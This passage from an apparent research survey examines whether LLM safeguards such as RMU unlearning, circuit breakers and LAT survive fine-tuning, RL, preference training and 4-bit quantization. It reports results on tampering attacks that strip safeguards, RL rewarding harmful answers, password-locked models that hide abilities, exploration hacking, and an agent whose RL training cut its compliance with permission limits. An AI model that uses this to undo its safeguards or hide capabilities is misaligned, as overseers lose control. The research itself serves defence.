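| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | −2% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.67 | 7% | 1.3 |
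| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 81% | 1.2 |

RepNoise pushes activations on the forget set towards random noise, and PB&J removes chosen directions from the activation space. ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on other data, and TAR trains the model to resist simulated fine-tuning.

TAR kept 81% of its effect, but the model could barely hold a conversation, judging by its MT-Bench score. Among the methods that left a usable model, RMU kept the most, at 30%. Circuit breakers had the best balance of forgetting and general ability before tampering, and would have ranked first in an evaluation that stopped there, but they lost nine-tenths of their effect after tampering.

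LAT made things worse here, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found that it slowed relearning. However, the model with LAT started from weaker unlearning, and each figure is the maximum over many attempts on a single base model. It is still unclear whether LAT helps a safeguard survive fine-tuning.

The table's figures are worst cases and shouldn't be taken as estimates for ordinary fine-tuning. Che and colleagues also tested benign fine-tuning, using 50 updates of a low-rank adapter on 400 WikiText passages. Across their 65 models, the results correlated more closely with those of the simpler prompt attacks than with those of deliberate fine-tuning. The test was also mild, because WikiText was the retain set. The unlearning methods had just trained the models to stay unchanged on that kind of text, so there was little for further training on it to correct.

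Four of the eight runs that the paper counts as adversarial drew on WMDP's collection of non-hazardous biology papers. In one of them, a single update on 64 such papers raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A pharmaceutical company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own literature would be training on similar text, so it could restore the unlearned knowledge without intending to.

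Retraining also restores knowledge of facts that are not in the new data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that RMU's biology score on such facts rose from 26.7% to 49.8%.

For harmful requests in general, circuit breakers resist further fine-tuning somewhat longer than plain refusal training. *HARC* (2026) compares several defences on Llama-3.1-8B by having an adversary fine-tune each on harmful examples. Ordinary safety fine-tuning failed after roughly 160 examples, while circuit breakers partly resisted up to about 400. That margin of about 240 examples is small compared with a fine-tuning stage that uses tens of thousands. RepBend, another representation-based defence, never failed, but it was already refusing nearly every request, including harmless ones. *HARC* attributes these differences to how much of the activation space each method changes, since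 a broader change takes more training to undo.

### What sets the speed

A simple approximation separates the factors. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new data, and g_forget the gradient of the loss on the forget set. One update with learning rate η changes the forget-set loss by about

−η · (g_new · g_forget)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, so the model gets better at predicting the forbidden text and the capability starts to return. When they are at right angles, the update has almost no effect on the capability. The data determine the direction of the update, and the learning rate and number of updates determine how far the weights move.

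The direction in which training moves the weights can matter far more than how far it moves them. The single update on biology papers moved the weights very little but restored much of the suppressed knowledge. By contrast, Li, Tao and colleagues took a model unlearned with gradient difference and trained it on news classification for 891 updates, and its score on the forgotten facts rose only from 19.3 to 22.2. The models and benchmarks differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very wide.

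The choice of data affects ordinary safeguards too. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on a general benign set raised the success rate of attacks by at most 2.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on legal and cybersecurity data made the models more vulnerable than that. General ability stayed stable in all cases, so standard capability tests would not have detected the change.

When the training data is harmful, longer training and higher learning rates do more damage. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against malicious fine-tuning to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained them on harmful examples for three full passes through the data. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT, which scores harmful replies from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest of three learning rates,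 every defended model finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

None of the six is a circuit breaker, LAT or RMU, but one, Vaccine, works much like LAT because it trains a model to refuse while an adversary perturbs its activations. Zloczower and colleagues argue that such methods protect the model only within the range of changes allowed for in training, and that enough further training moves the model outside that range. LAT has the same weakness because it limits its perturbations to a size ε. The erosion was uneven, though. The defence VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability.

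The evidence on full and low-rank updates is less clear. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that forgotten facts returned faster and more completely when they trained low-rank adapters than when they trained all the weights, although adapters might be expected to protect a safeguard because they restrict how the weights can change. However, the adapter runs used a learning rate 50 times higher. Adapters normally need a higher rate, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the adapters or the learning rate caused the difference. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments the protection faded on average over both kinds of update, so a customer who trains only an adapter has no good reason to assume that the safeguard is intact.

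### Topic or sentence structure

Until recently, the usual explanation for benign relearning was shared subject matter, so that fine-tuning on text about wizards would restore a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, supported this. It fine-tuned unlearned models on three sets of text with high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic, and the models recovered more knowledge when the text was more relevant.

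Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR compared the sets after one pass through each, so models trained on larger sets received more updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, Latin filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

They propose that syntax is the main driver of recovery, and they tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The model unlearned ten invented authors and was then asked for their full names. One fine-tuning set contained other facts about the same ten authors, while the other asked for full names in the same wording, but about different people. In a detailed comparison, fine-tuning on the first set recovered no names after 47 updates, while fine-tuning on the second recovered 80% of them after 23. Neither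 set contained the answers, and a model that had never seen the ten authors recovered no names from either.

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrasing of an answer and leaves the fact itself in place. When they supplied the opening words, "The full name of the author is", the unlearned model completed about 90% of the names. Fine-tuning on similar questions restores the phrasing, and with it the names. To test this, they paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning. With enough unlearning, neither supplying the opening words nor fine-tuning on the same question format recovered anything. This is good evidence for their explanation in TOFU, where questions and answers are unusually repetitive.

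The case is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it on part of a biochemistry review in which they had replaced key terms with nonsense. After about 24 updates, the model answered questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. But the test had only five questions, and the altered text still named the enzyme under discussion, so it kept some of the topic. Their reanalysis of BLUR also rests on small differences. They measure similarity by the number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, and the three Harry Potter sets score between 0.177 and 0.189.

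Similar topic and similar syntax can each make g_new point towards g_forget. Yoon and colleagues found that gradients from their same-wording set aligned more closely with those of the target questions. The harmless biology papers that Che and colleagues used share both subject and academic style with the forget set, which may be why training on them undid the unlearning so fast. Before training, a developer could measure gradient alignment on the planned fine-tuning set, which would be more reliable than searching the set for banned topics.

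It isn't clear that the syntax explanation applies to representation-level methods. Yoon and colleagues tested three methods that train on the model's outputs. RMU treats every forget-set token alike, so there is no obvious reason it would suppress phrasing more than facts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of benign relearning, but it excludes RMU and similar methods, along with any knowledge a model acquired in pretraining. If syntax does matter for circuit breakers, which would be easy to test, the risk would lie in step-by-step instructions, a format common to harmful replies and ordinary help.

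### Are these tests harsher than a real pipeline?

These tests differ in some ways from production fine-tuning. Deliberate attacks use data that no developer would choose, and Che and colleagues report the worst result for the defense across many attempts. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training, and the team fine-tuned them on plain text without safety examples, whereas a production fine-tuning set normally includes refusals.

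A few such examples can restore a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 benign examples broke a model's refusals, and ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The refusals evidently hadn't been erased, and a developer who mixes safety data into fine-tuning might never see them fail.

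But this concerns ordinary refusal training. Refusal examples train a model's outputs, and nothing in them would restore the changes that RMU or a circuit breaker made to its activations. Mixing them in could even hide the loss of those changes, because the model would keep refusing plain harmful requests after losing its resistance to jailbreaks or its unlearning.

The tests are also much milder than a real pipeline because they are shorter. Che and colleagues fine-tuned for between one and 50 updates. O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 in their deliberate runs, but the final stage of their pretraining took 11,921 updates, each on about 128 times as much text as an update in those runs. Half of the data in that stage was instructions and academic writing. A large production fine-tuning set is similarly broad and probably contains both harmless biology and exam-style questions, the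 two kinds of data that these experiments give most reason to worry about.

Damage won't grow in proportion to the number of updates, because many gradients in a mixed dataset cancel out and gradients shrink as the model fits the data. Still, the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* is hard to dismiss as too harsh, because Wikipedia text at a normal learning rate is about as mild as fine-tuning gets. Unless a developer has measured otherwise, it is sensible to assume that circuit breakers applied before a full fine-tuning stage will not work after it. The same assumption is reasonable for RMU when the fine-tuning data include biology, and less certain when they don't.

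### Larger models

All of this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on relevant data generally restores suppressed knowledge quickly across several model families and in models as small as 1.3 billion parameters, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one architecture. The exact numbers generalize much less well. RMU's surviving share on FaithUn differed by 12 percentage points between two models of nearly the same size, and VAA held up on one 7-billion-parameter model but not on the others.

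A larger model could lose a safeguard's effects more slowly or more quickly. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, which would slow the loss, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which would speed it up. They also have more knowledge to recover. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B, only slightly larger but trained on far more data, answered 72.4%. If a safeguard reduced both to chance and then failed completely, Llama-3.1-8B would regain about 20 percentage points more.

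## Do they survive preference optimization and reinforcement learning?

Results for circuit breakers, LAT or RMU followed by preference training or RL are hard to find. In the closest tests, models protected with RepNoise, a related method, went through RL that deliberately rewarded harmful answers, and they lost the protection within 50 steps. Ordinary preference training and RL look much less damaging, but most of that evidence comes from safeguards that train a model's outputs.

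### The closest tests

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers and with LAT. Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness under its worst attack. But the attacks consist of supervised fine-tuning and perturbations of internal representations, so the results don't show what training on preference pairs or a reward would do.

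Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) did test RL in *Token Buncher*. They applied RepNoise to three models, then trained them with a reward for harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a common RL algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

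| Model | Untreated, before RL | RepNoise, before RL | Untreated, after RL | RepNoise, after RL | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8 | 3.0 | 45.8 | 49.8 | −9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 6.0 | 45.0 | 48.5 | −9% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.5 | 7.8 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 12% |

The last column uses the untreated model after the same RL as its baseline. The usual surviving share would be far below zero, because the RL also made the untreated models much more willing to answer. By either measure, almost none of the treatment's effect was left. Standard capability tests would not have shown the change, since the untreated Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.4% on grade-school mathematics before this RL and 89.2% after it.

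RepNoise is similar enough to RMU for this result to be a bad sign for RMU, but the test was harsh because the reward directly favoured the behaviour that the safeguard blocked. RepNoise may also have been poorly tuned, since Feng and colleagues used its default settings, which cut the smallest model's mathematics score from 81% to 61% before any RL.

Their own defence, TokenBuncher, did much better. It trains a model to answer harmful requests with almost no variation, so that RL has few alternatives to reinforce. They put a protected Qwen2.5-3B through ordinary training and then through the harmful RL. The model ended up giving harmful replies to 0.0% of HarmBench requests when the ordinary training was preference training on 10,000 pairs, and to 0.25% when it was RL on mathematics problems. So a safeguard can survive ordinary preference training or RL and still resist relearning afterwards.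 TokenBuncher works on output probabilities, though, and a safeguard that works on activations could behave differently.

### What ordinary training does to safety

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used form of preference training that needs no separate grader. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

−log σ( β·[ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

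where σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the reference copy does. Like the drift penalty in RL, it depends only on output probabilities. The responses also come from a fixed dataset, which means that DPO can train a model on text that its safeguard would stop it from writing.

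In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO twice on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first round taught them to use tools safely, for example by checking a patient's records before changing a dose, and the second made them more helpful. After the second round, 84% of the safety gain remained, measured as in the last column of the table, although Plaut had expected safety to degrade dramatically.

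This result probably overstates how well safe behaviour survives DPO. The safety-trained model was the reference copy in the second round, which discouraged drift away from safe behaviour, and both rounds used the same 72 training tasks. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in this setting, because a model that gathers information before acting often does well on both.

The results for RL on reasoning and general tasks are mixed. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) concludes that RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, can improve reasoning without degrading safety. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares GRPO on general prompts alone with GRPO on a mix of general and safety prompts. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for an ordinary Qwen3-4B, but by only 1.4 points for a version trained on safety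 before post-training. Part of the 13.2-point difference may be safety that the ordinary model never gained, rather than safety it lost during RL.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found more erosion. They gave models safety training with GRPO or with a variant designed to withstand later training, and then used GRPO to make them more helpful. The closer the safety training was to ordinary GRPO, the more safety the models lost. They also tested a circuit-broken Llama-3, which matched the model trained with the robust variant on one harmfulness test after mild supervised fine-tuning. That is more encouraging than the WikiText result in *Deep Ignorance*, but it doesn't show whether circuit breakers would survive RL.

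The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model gives limited protection because developers compute it on the prompts used in RL. If those are all mathematics problems, the model's answers to questions about pathogens can change without penalty.

### When would RL bring a suppressed capability back?

RL could plausibly leave a suppressed capability suppressed, because the model never writes anything that uses it and so there is nothing to reinforce. It could also plausibly revive the capability, because using it earns a higher reward. A small model covers both cases.

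Suppose a model can respond to a prompt either by using the suppressed capability, with probability p and average reward r₁, or without it, with average reward r₀. Its average reward is J = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. If z is the log-odds of using the capability, log(p/(1 − p)), then

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

RL increases z in proportion to this quantity. The increase is small if the capability rarely appears, and zero if using it doesn't raise the reward.

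A model that has unlearned hazardous biology might then go through RL on 5,000 mathematics problems, with four sampled responses to each. If the biology appears in one response per million, the expected number of appearances in the 20,000 responses is 0.02, so about 98% of such runs would never sample it. Even if it did appear, it would not help solve the problem, so r₁ − r₀ would be zero.

Suppose the RL uses four-option biology questions. The model draws on the suppressed knowledge in 10% of its responses and is right in 90% of those. Otherwise it guesses and is right 25% of the time. Its overall score is then 31.5%, close to the 31.2% that Zephyr-7B scored after RMU. The push is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.0585, about 90,000 times as strong as it would be if the model used the knowledge in one response in a million and the rewards were the same. The push also grows as the model uses the knowledge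 more often, until p reaches 50%. The few points that RMU leaves above chance could therefore matter a great deal, if they reflect remaining knowledge and not just good test-taking.

Several experiments fit the first prediction. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that GRPO loses its learning signal when the sampled responses don't differ in safety, even if unsafe behaviour remains. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow false hints in exam questions, then tried to remove the behaviour. GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, which followed the hints 71.9% of the time before GRPO and 74.8% after. The model's accuracy on questions without hints also nearly halved, so the training may have gone wrong. When a short round of SFT first gave GRPO some good responses to reinforce, the rate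 fell to 1.3%. On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO cut the rate from 70.3% to 6.6% without this SFT step.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, likewise found that RL failed to recover strongly suppressed capabilities that SFT quickly restored.

Other results fit the second prediction. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. RL often recovered the ability when a grader could score the answers, though less reliably than training on good demonstrations. RL can also weaken safe behaviour that makes rewards harder to earn. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model working under restricted permissions completed its tasks safely in 72.9% of attempts. RL that rewarded only task success reduced this to 25.0%, while RL that also penalised violations raised it to 91.7%.

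Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure can survive even RL by an attacker. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to give convincing but badly flawed answers if someone removes its refusals. RL that rewarded compliance removed Qwen3-14B's refusals, but 53% to 65% of the answers still had fatal flaws, compared with 7% to 8% for undefended models. The reward didn't depend on whether an answer was correct, so fixing the flaws would not have raised it.

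RL is most likely to weaken circuit breakers because they sometimes activate on harmless requests. They made Llama-3 refuse more of these requests, and a grader trained on human preferences would probably score those refusals poorly. RL would then make the circuit breaker less likely to activate on harmless requests, and perhaps on harmful ones too. This is a conjecture, but it would apply even if no one rewarded harmful answers.

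The two ways of responding are also separate in the small model above, but in a real network they share weights. RL on mathematics could damage the layers that RMU changed without sampling any biology, just as SFT on unrelated text can.

### Changes inside the model

If RL changes a model less than SFT does, this sort of accidental damage should be rarer under RL. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT on mathematics problems and then with RL on the same data. SFT raised the average log-probability of the tokens they examined by 0.448. RL changed the average by only −0.0002, because increases and decreases cancelled out.

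The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, which raised accuracy on the problems from 48% to 75%. The RL stage that followed left accuracy at 73%, so the model had learned little from RL that this test could detect. An RL run that greatly improves a model's reasoning might change the model far more.

DPO may change a model's internal processing less than online RL, in which the model learns from responses it generates during training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) summarises earlier work that found consistent changes in activations after online RL, but weaker or inconsistent ones after DPO. One of the studies it cites found that DPO bypasses an ability acquired in pretraining but doesn't remove it. A suppressed capability might stay suppressed after DPO for the same reason, although nothing in that work tests this.

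The training method also affects how a model implements refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with plain SFT, with SFT on written safety reasoning, and with ORPO, another preference method that learns from fixed pairs. In each model, they extracted the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based SFT. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the most influence on refusal after plain SFT was a single attention head, a block that moves information between tokens. After reasoning-based SFT, it was an MLP in the last layer.

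In most of the trained models, the first layer already had some influence on refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining supplies the concept of harm. If so, later preference training might leave a circuit breaker's detection of harm largely intact while changing how the model responds to it. Their results can't confirm this, because they applied each method to a base model and never applied one method after another. They also didn't test online RL.

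### Leakage through the reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Unlearned content could appear in the trace even if the answer omits it, such as when the trace includes a hazardous fact but the model then refuses to answer. WMDP scoring counts only the chosen option, so it would miss content that appears only in the trace.

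RL can encourage such leakage if the reward depends only on the final answer. In the biology example above, the model answers correctly more often when it recalls the suppressed facts in its trace, so RL reinforces the recall along with the answer. A safety reward that checks only the final answer would not discourage this recall.

RMU and circuit breakers have one advantage here because both apply their losses to individual tokens wherever they occur, so in principle they could disrupt hazardous text in a trace as well as in an answer. But the research papers in RMU's forget set and the harmful replies that Zou and colleagues used look different from a trace full of false starts and self-correction, and RL may increase the difference.

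In *Fool's Gold*, a trained safeguard still worked when the model used its reasoning trace, but apparently less well than without it. With the trace, 36% to 38% of the defended model's answers had fatal flaws, against 9% to 16% for undefended models.

Unlearning can also affect the trace and the answer differently. Zhou and colleagues found that it can make a worked solution less likely while making its final answer more likely. A developer who looked only at the answer would conclude that the unlearning had failed. In the opposite case, the answer would show no sign of the material while the trace still contained it, so a thorough test has to score both.

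Even if unlearning completely removes some content, a capable model may be able to derive it again from the knowledge that remains. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a test in which a model unlearns an algorithm and then tries to reinvent it, with varying levels of hints.

### Unlearning after reinforcement learning

Unlearning after RL avoids these problems but risks damaging the model's reasoning ability. Zhou and colleagues tried to make their RL-trained model forget three areas of mathematics while keeping the rest. They used gradient ascent to raise the loss on the data to be forgotten (the forget set), first updating all the weights and then only 96 of the 112 attention matrices. They chose these matrices by how RL had changed them and how closely that change aligned with the forget-set gradient.

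| Version of the model | Areas to forget | Areas to keep | Grade-school problems | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 30.0% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Unlearning on all weights | 14.7% | 28.0% | 67.2% | 37.6% |
| Unlearning on selected matrices | 24.7% | 38.0% | 74.2% | 37.7% |

Unlearning on all the weights halved the score on the target areas but also lowered the score on the areas meant to be kept by more than ten points. Raising the learning rate by 40% reduced accuracy on grade-school problems to 5%. The selective version caused almost no collateral damage but removed much less of the target knowledge, with only eight fewer correct answers out of 150.

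MMLU scores barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the loss of reasoning. For a reasoning model, the surviving share should be reported with both a reasoning score and an MMLU score.

RMU may do less damage than this. In that experiment, the areas to forget and to keep were both mathematics and probably share many skills, whereas hazardous biology has less in common with algebra. RMU also makes a smaller edit and heavily penalizes drift. But its retain set, WikiText, contains little that resembles a long chain of reasoning, so the penalty might not protect what the model learned from RL. Adding the model's own harmless reasoning traces to the retain set would be a simple way to test this.

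## Do they survive quantization and pruning?

Unlearning usually survives quantization to 8 bits. At 4 bits, results range from almost complete recovery of the unlearned material to no recovery, with RMU in between. Refusal training is just as uneven at 4 bits. For circuit breakers and LAT-trained refusals, we mostly have to infer the outcome from tests of other methods.

The simplest kind of quantization uses no new training data, so unlike fine-tuning, it can't teach the model anything. If a capability returns after this kind of quantization, it was still in the weights beforehand.

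### How rounding can undo a small change

A simple quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With N bits, the step between neighbouring points is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest absolute value among the weights that share the grid. If that value is 0.4, the step is 0.4/8 = 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.4/128, or about 0.003, at 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning has moved one of these weights by 0.001. Unless the move crosses the midpoint between two grid points, the old and new weights round to the same value and the change disappears. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, the chance of crossing a midpoint is 0.001/0.05 = 2% at 4 bits and 0.001/0.003125 = 32% at 8 bits.

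Real updates can be much smaller than 0.001. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after unlearning news articles. The weights had changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% had not changed at all. After 4-bit rounding, at least 99.9% of the weights had the same value in both versions.

That figure isn't decisive, because the overlap was already 99% at 8 bits, where unlearning usually survives. One reason for the high overlap is that Mishra and Mehreen used a very coarse grid, with a single step size for a whole weight matrix or even the whole model. According to *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), the common tools GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes set a separate step size for each group of 128 weights. Most groups contain no extreme weight, so their steps are finer.

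Another reason is that weights crossing a midpoint move by a full step. In the example, 4-bit rounding erases 98% of the changes but makes the other 2% fifty times larger, so the average change is still 0.001. Rounding mainly adds randomness, and how much this matters depends on whether the changes combine to produce an effect.

If a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, and each input's weight has changed by 0.001, the changes shift the sum by about 4.1 when they all push it the same way. Rounding the weights to 4 bits leaves the expected shift at 4.1 but adds random variation of about 0.45. If the changes push in unrelated directions, they shift the sum by only about 0.06, which is much smaller than the random variation. Mishra and Mehreen measured an average weight change of 0.00003. Changes of that size shift the sum by only 0.12 even when they all push the same way, and the random variation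 is then 0.08. In this simple model, a safety method is more likely to survive rounding if its weight changes are large or consistently push the same way.

### Unlearning at 4 bits

The best-known evidence that quantization can reverse unlearning comes from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the MUSE benchmark. In the NEWS part of MUSE, a model is fine-tuned on BBC articles and then has to forget some of them. In the BOOKS part, it has to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them. MUSE scores how closely the model reproduces the forgotten text word for word, and how well it answers questions about the forget and retain sets. It also supplies a reference model fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

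The main experiments tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which treats the forget set as dispreferred responses. Each method was tested alone and with two kinds of penalty for changing behaviour on the retain set. At full precision, the models trained with a penalty kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and this rose to 83% at 4 bits. Quantization therefore reduced the share of knowledge removed from 79% to 17%, so about 22% of the unlearning effect survived.

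Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. On BOOKS, one version of gradient ascent cut word-for-word recall from 99.8 to 13.0. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits left recall at 12.4, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised recall to 75.6, or 89% of the original model's score at 4 bits. On NEWS, GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as simple rounding, although they handle rounding error more carefully.

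The reference model, which was never trained on the novels, scored 14.3 on word-for-word recall of them at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. Quantization therefore doesn't create knowledge of the books, and the knowledge that came back in the unlearned models had only been suppressed.

All of these methods train on the model's outputs. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also tested RMU, with and without LAT, on BOOKS. Each cell in the table gives the score at full precision and then after quantization.

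| Model | Word-for-word recall of the novels | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8, 85.3 | 59.4, 36.8 | 66.9, 50.5 |
| Reference, not trained on the novels | 14.3, 13.6 | 28.9, 24.1 | 74.5, 62.0 |
| RMU | 14.2, 50.5 | 0.0, 29.3 | 0.0, 41.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 11.7, 43.0 | 0.0, 27.4 | 0.0, 37.9 |

At full precision, the RMU model and the version with LAT added had lost all their retain-set knowledge as well as their knowledge of the novels. On a measure of how varied the models' writing was, the original model scored 573, the RMU model 69, and the version with LAT 2, so the LAT version's output must have been almost pure repetition. Quantization raised knowledge of the novels from zero to 29.3 with RMU and to 27.4 with LAT added, but it also repaired the damage to the models, so a surviving share of the unlearning calculated from those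 zeros would mean very little.

A fairer comparison uses only the 4-bit scores. At 4 bits, the original model scores 85.3 on word-for-word recall and the reference model scores 13.6, so perfect unlearning would lower the score by 71.7 points. RMU achieved 49% of that reduction (34.8 points), and RMU with LAT achieved 59%. For knowledge of the novels, RMU achieved 59% of the possible reduction and RMU with LAT achieved 74%. So both models still had a good part of their unlearning at 4 bits, although even with LAT the recall score was 43, which is too high to satisfy a copyright holder. LAT seems to have helped, but this is one experiment on one model.

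### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning experiments use low learning rates, typically 10⁻⁵ or less, and the retain penalty discourages large changes. This explanation fits both the difference between 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and the rise in retain-set scores along with forget-set scores, since random damage from rounding would be unlikely to improve a model's knowledge.

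Small learning rates can't be the whole explanation. The BOOKS model learned the novels at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in five passes through the data, and unlearning used the same rate and number of passes. Yet 4-bit rounding preserved most of the original learning and undid most of the unlearning. A plausible reason is that learning pushed the weights consistently in one direction, while the retain penalty kept pulling the unlearning updates back, making their net change smaller and less coordinated. Nobody seems to have measured this directly.

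Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods on the same benchmark with Llama-2-7B and got quite different results. On BOOKS, gradient ascent with either retain penalty cut word-for-word recall to zero, and it stayed at zero at 4 bits. Knowledge of the novels fell further after quantization instead of recovering, from 34.6 to 23.6 with one of the penalties. The base model differed from the one in Zhang's BOOKS experiments, and the penalty weights and other settings may have differed too. Evidently, knowing only which unlearning method was used is a poor way to predict whether its effect will survive quantization.

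How much unlearning survives may also depend on the kind of knowledge removed. Zhang and colleagues also tested RWKU, a benchmark in which the model has to forget famous people it would normally have learned about during pretraining. On direct questions, about 56% of the unlearning survived 4-bit quantization for gradient ascent and 84% for negative preference optimization. On adversarial questions, the shares were 34% and 73%. These figures are probably too high, because quantization also lowers the scores of models that have unlearned nothing, and the team reported no 4-bit score for the original model. Even so, they suggest that the near-total recovery on MUSE may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, the kind that matters for hazardous biology.

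RMU did poorly on BOOKS at least partly because of how it was tuned. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, applied RMU to the same benchmark and cut word-for-word recall to 7.0 while keeping retain-set knowledge at 58.4, compared with 67.0 for the original model. These scores are at full precision, but they show that RMU can remove the novels without wrecking the model. Quantizing a well-tuned version like this one, rather than a broken one, would be a much better test of whether RMU's unlearning survives quantization.

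KUDA is another representation-level method, and its design should help it withstand rounding. Like circuit breakers, it pushes activations on the forget set away from their original state, but it changes only the last weight matrix of the MLP in a few layers, chosen because they contribute most to recalling facts. It also removes the part of each update that would most disturb activations on the retain set. On WMDP at full precision, KUDA lowered Qwen3-8B's biology score from 74.2% to 28.4% and its MMLU score from 73.0% to 68.9%. RMU lowered the biology score less, to 36.5%, and the MMLU score more, to 60.0%.

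Concentrating an update in fewer weights makes each change larger if the update's total size, measured as the square root of the summed squares, stays the same. Fitting it into 1% of the weights makes the typical change ten times as large. RMU edits about 7% of the weights in Zephyr-7B, so the typical change is nearly four times as large as if the same size of update covered the whole model. This is a reason to expect methods that edit a few layers to survive 4-bit quantization better than methods that edit everything, although a method that edits fewer weights may also make a smaller update overall.

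### Making unlearning survive rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate to as much as ten times its usual value and trains only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. On BOOKS, it reduced one gradient-ascent model's word-for-word recall after 4-bit quantization from 75.6 to 16.4, about the level of the reference model. Retain-set knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

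Limiting the training to selected parts of the network was essential. When the team applied the high learning rate to the whole network, the same method's retain-set knowledge fell to 1.6 at full precision, compared with 46.5 under SURE. In another case, SURE kept retain-set knowledge high but reduced the model's scores on general truthfulness and factual recall almost to zero. The team describes SURE as highly sensitive to its settings.

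Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, look at how quickly the loss changes around the unlearned weights. If rounding moves the weights by d, the loss changes by approximately

g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient and H describes the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes. In a flat region both terms are small, and rounding does little harm. The team found that unlearned models tend to sit in a sharp, narrow region of the forget loss, while the retain loss around them is much flatter.

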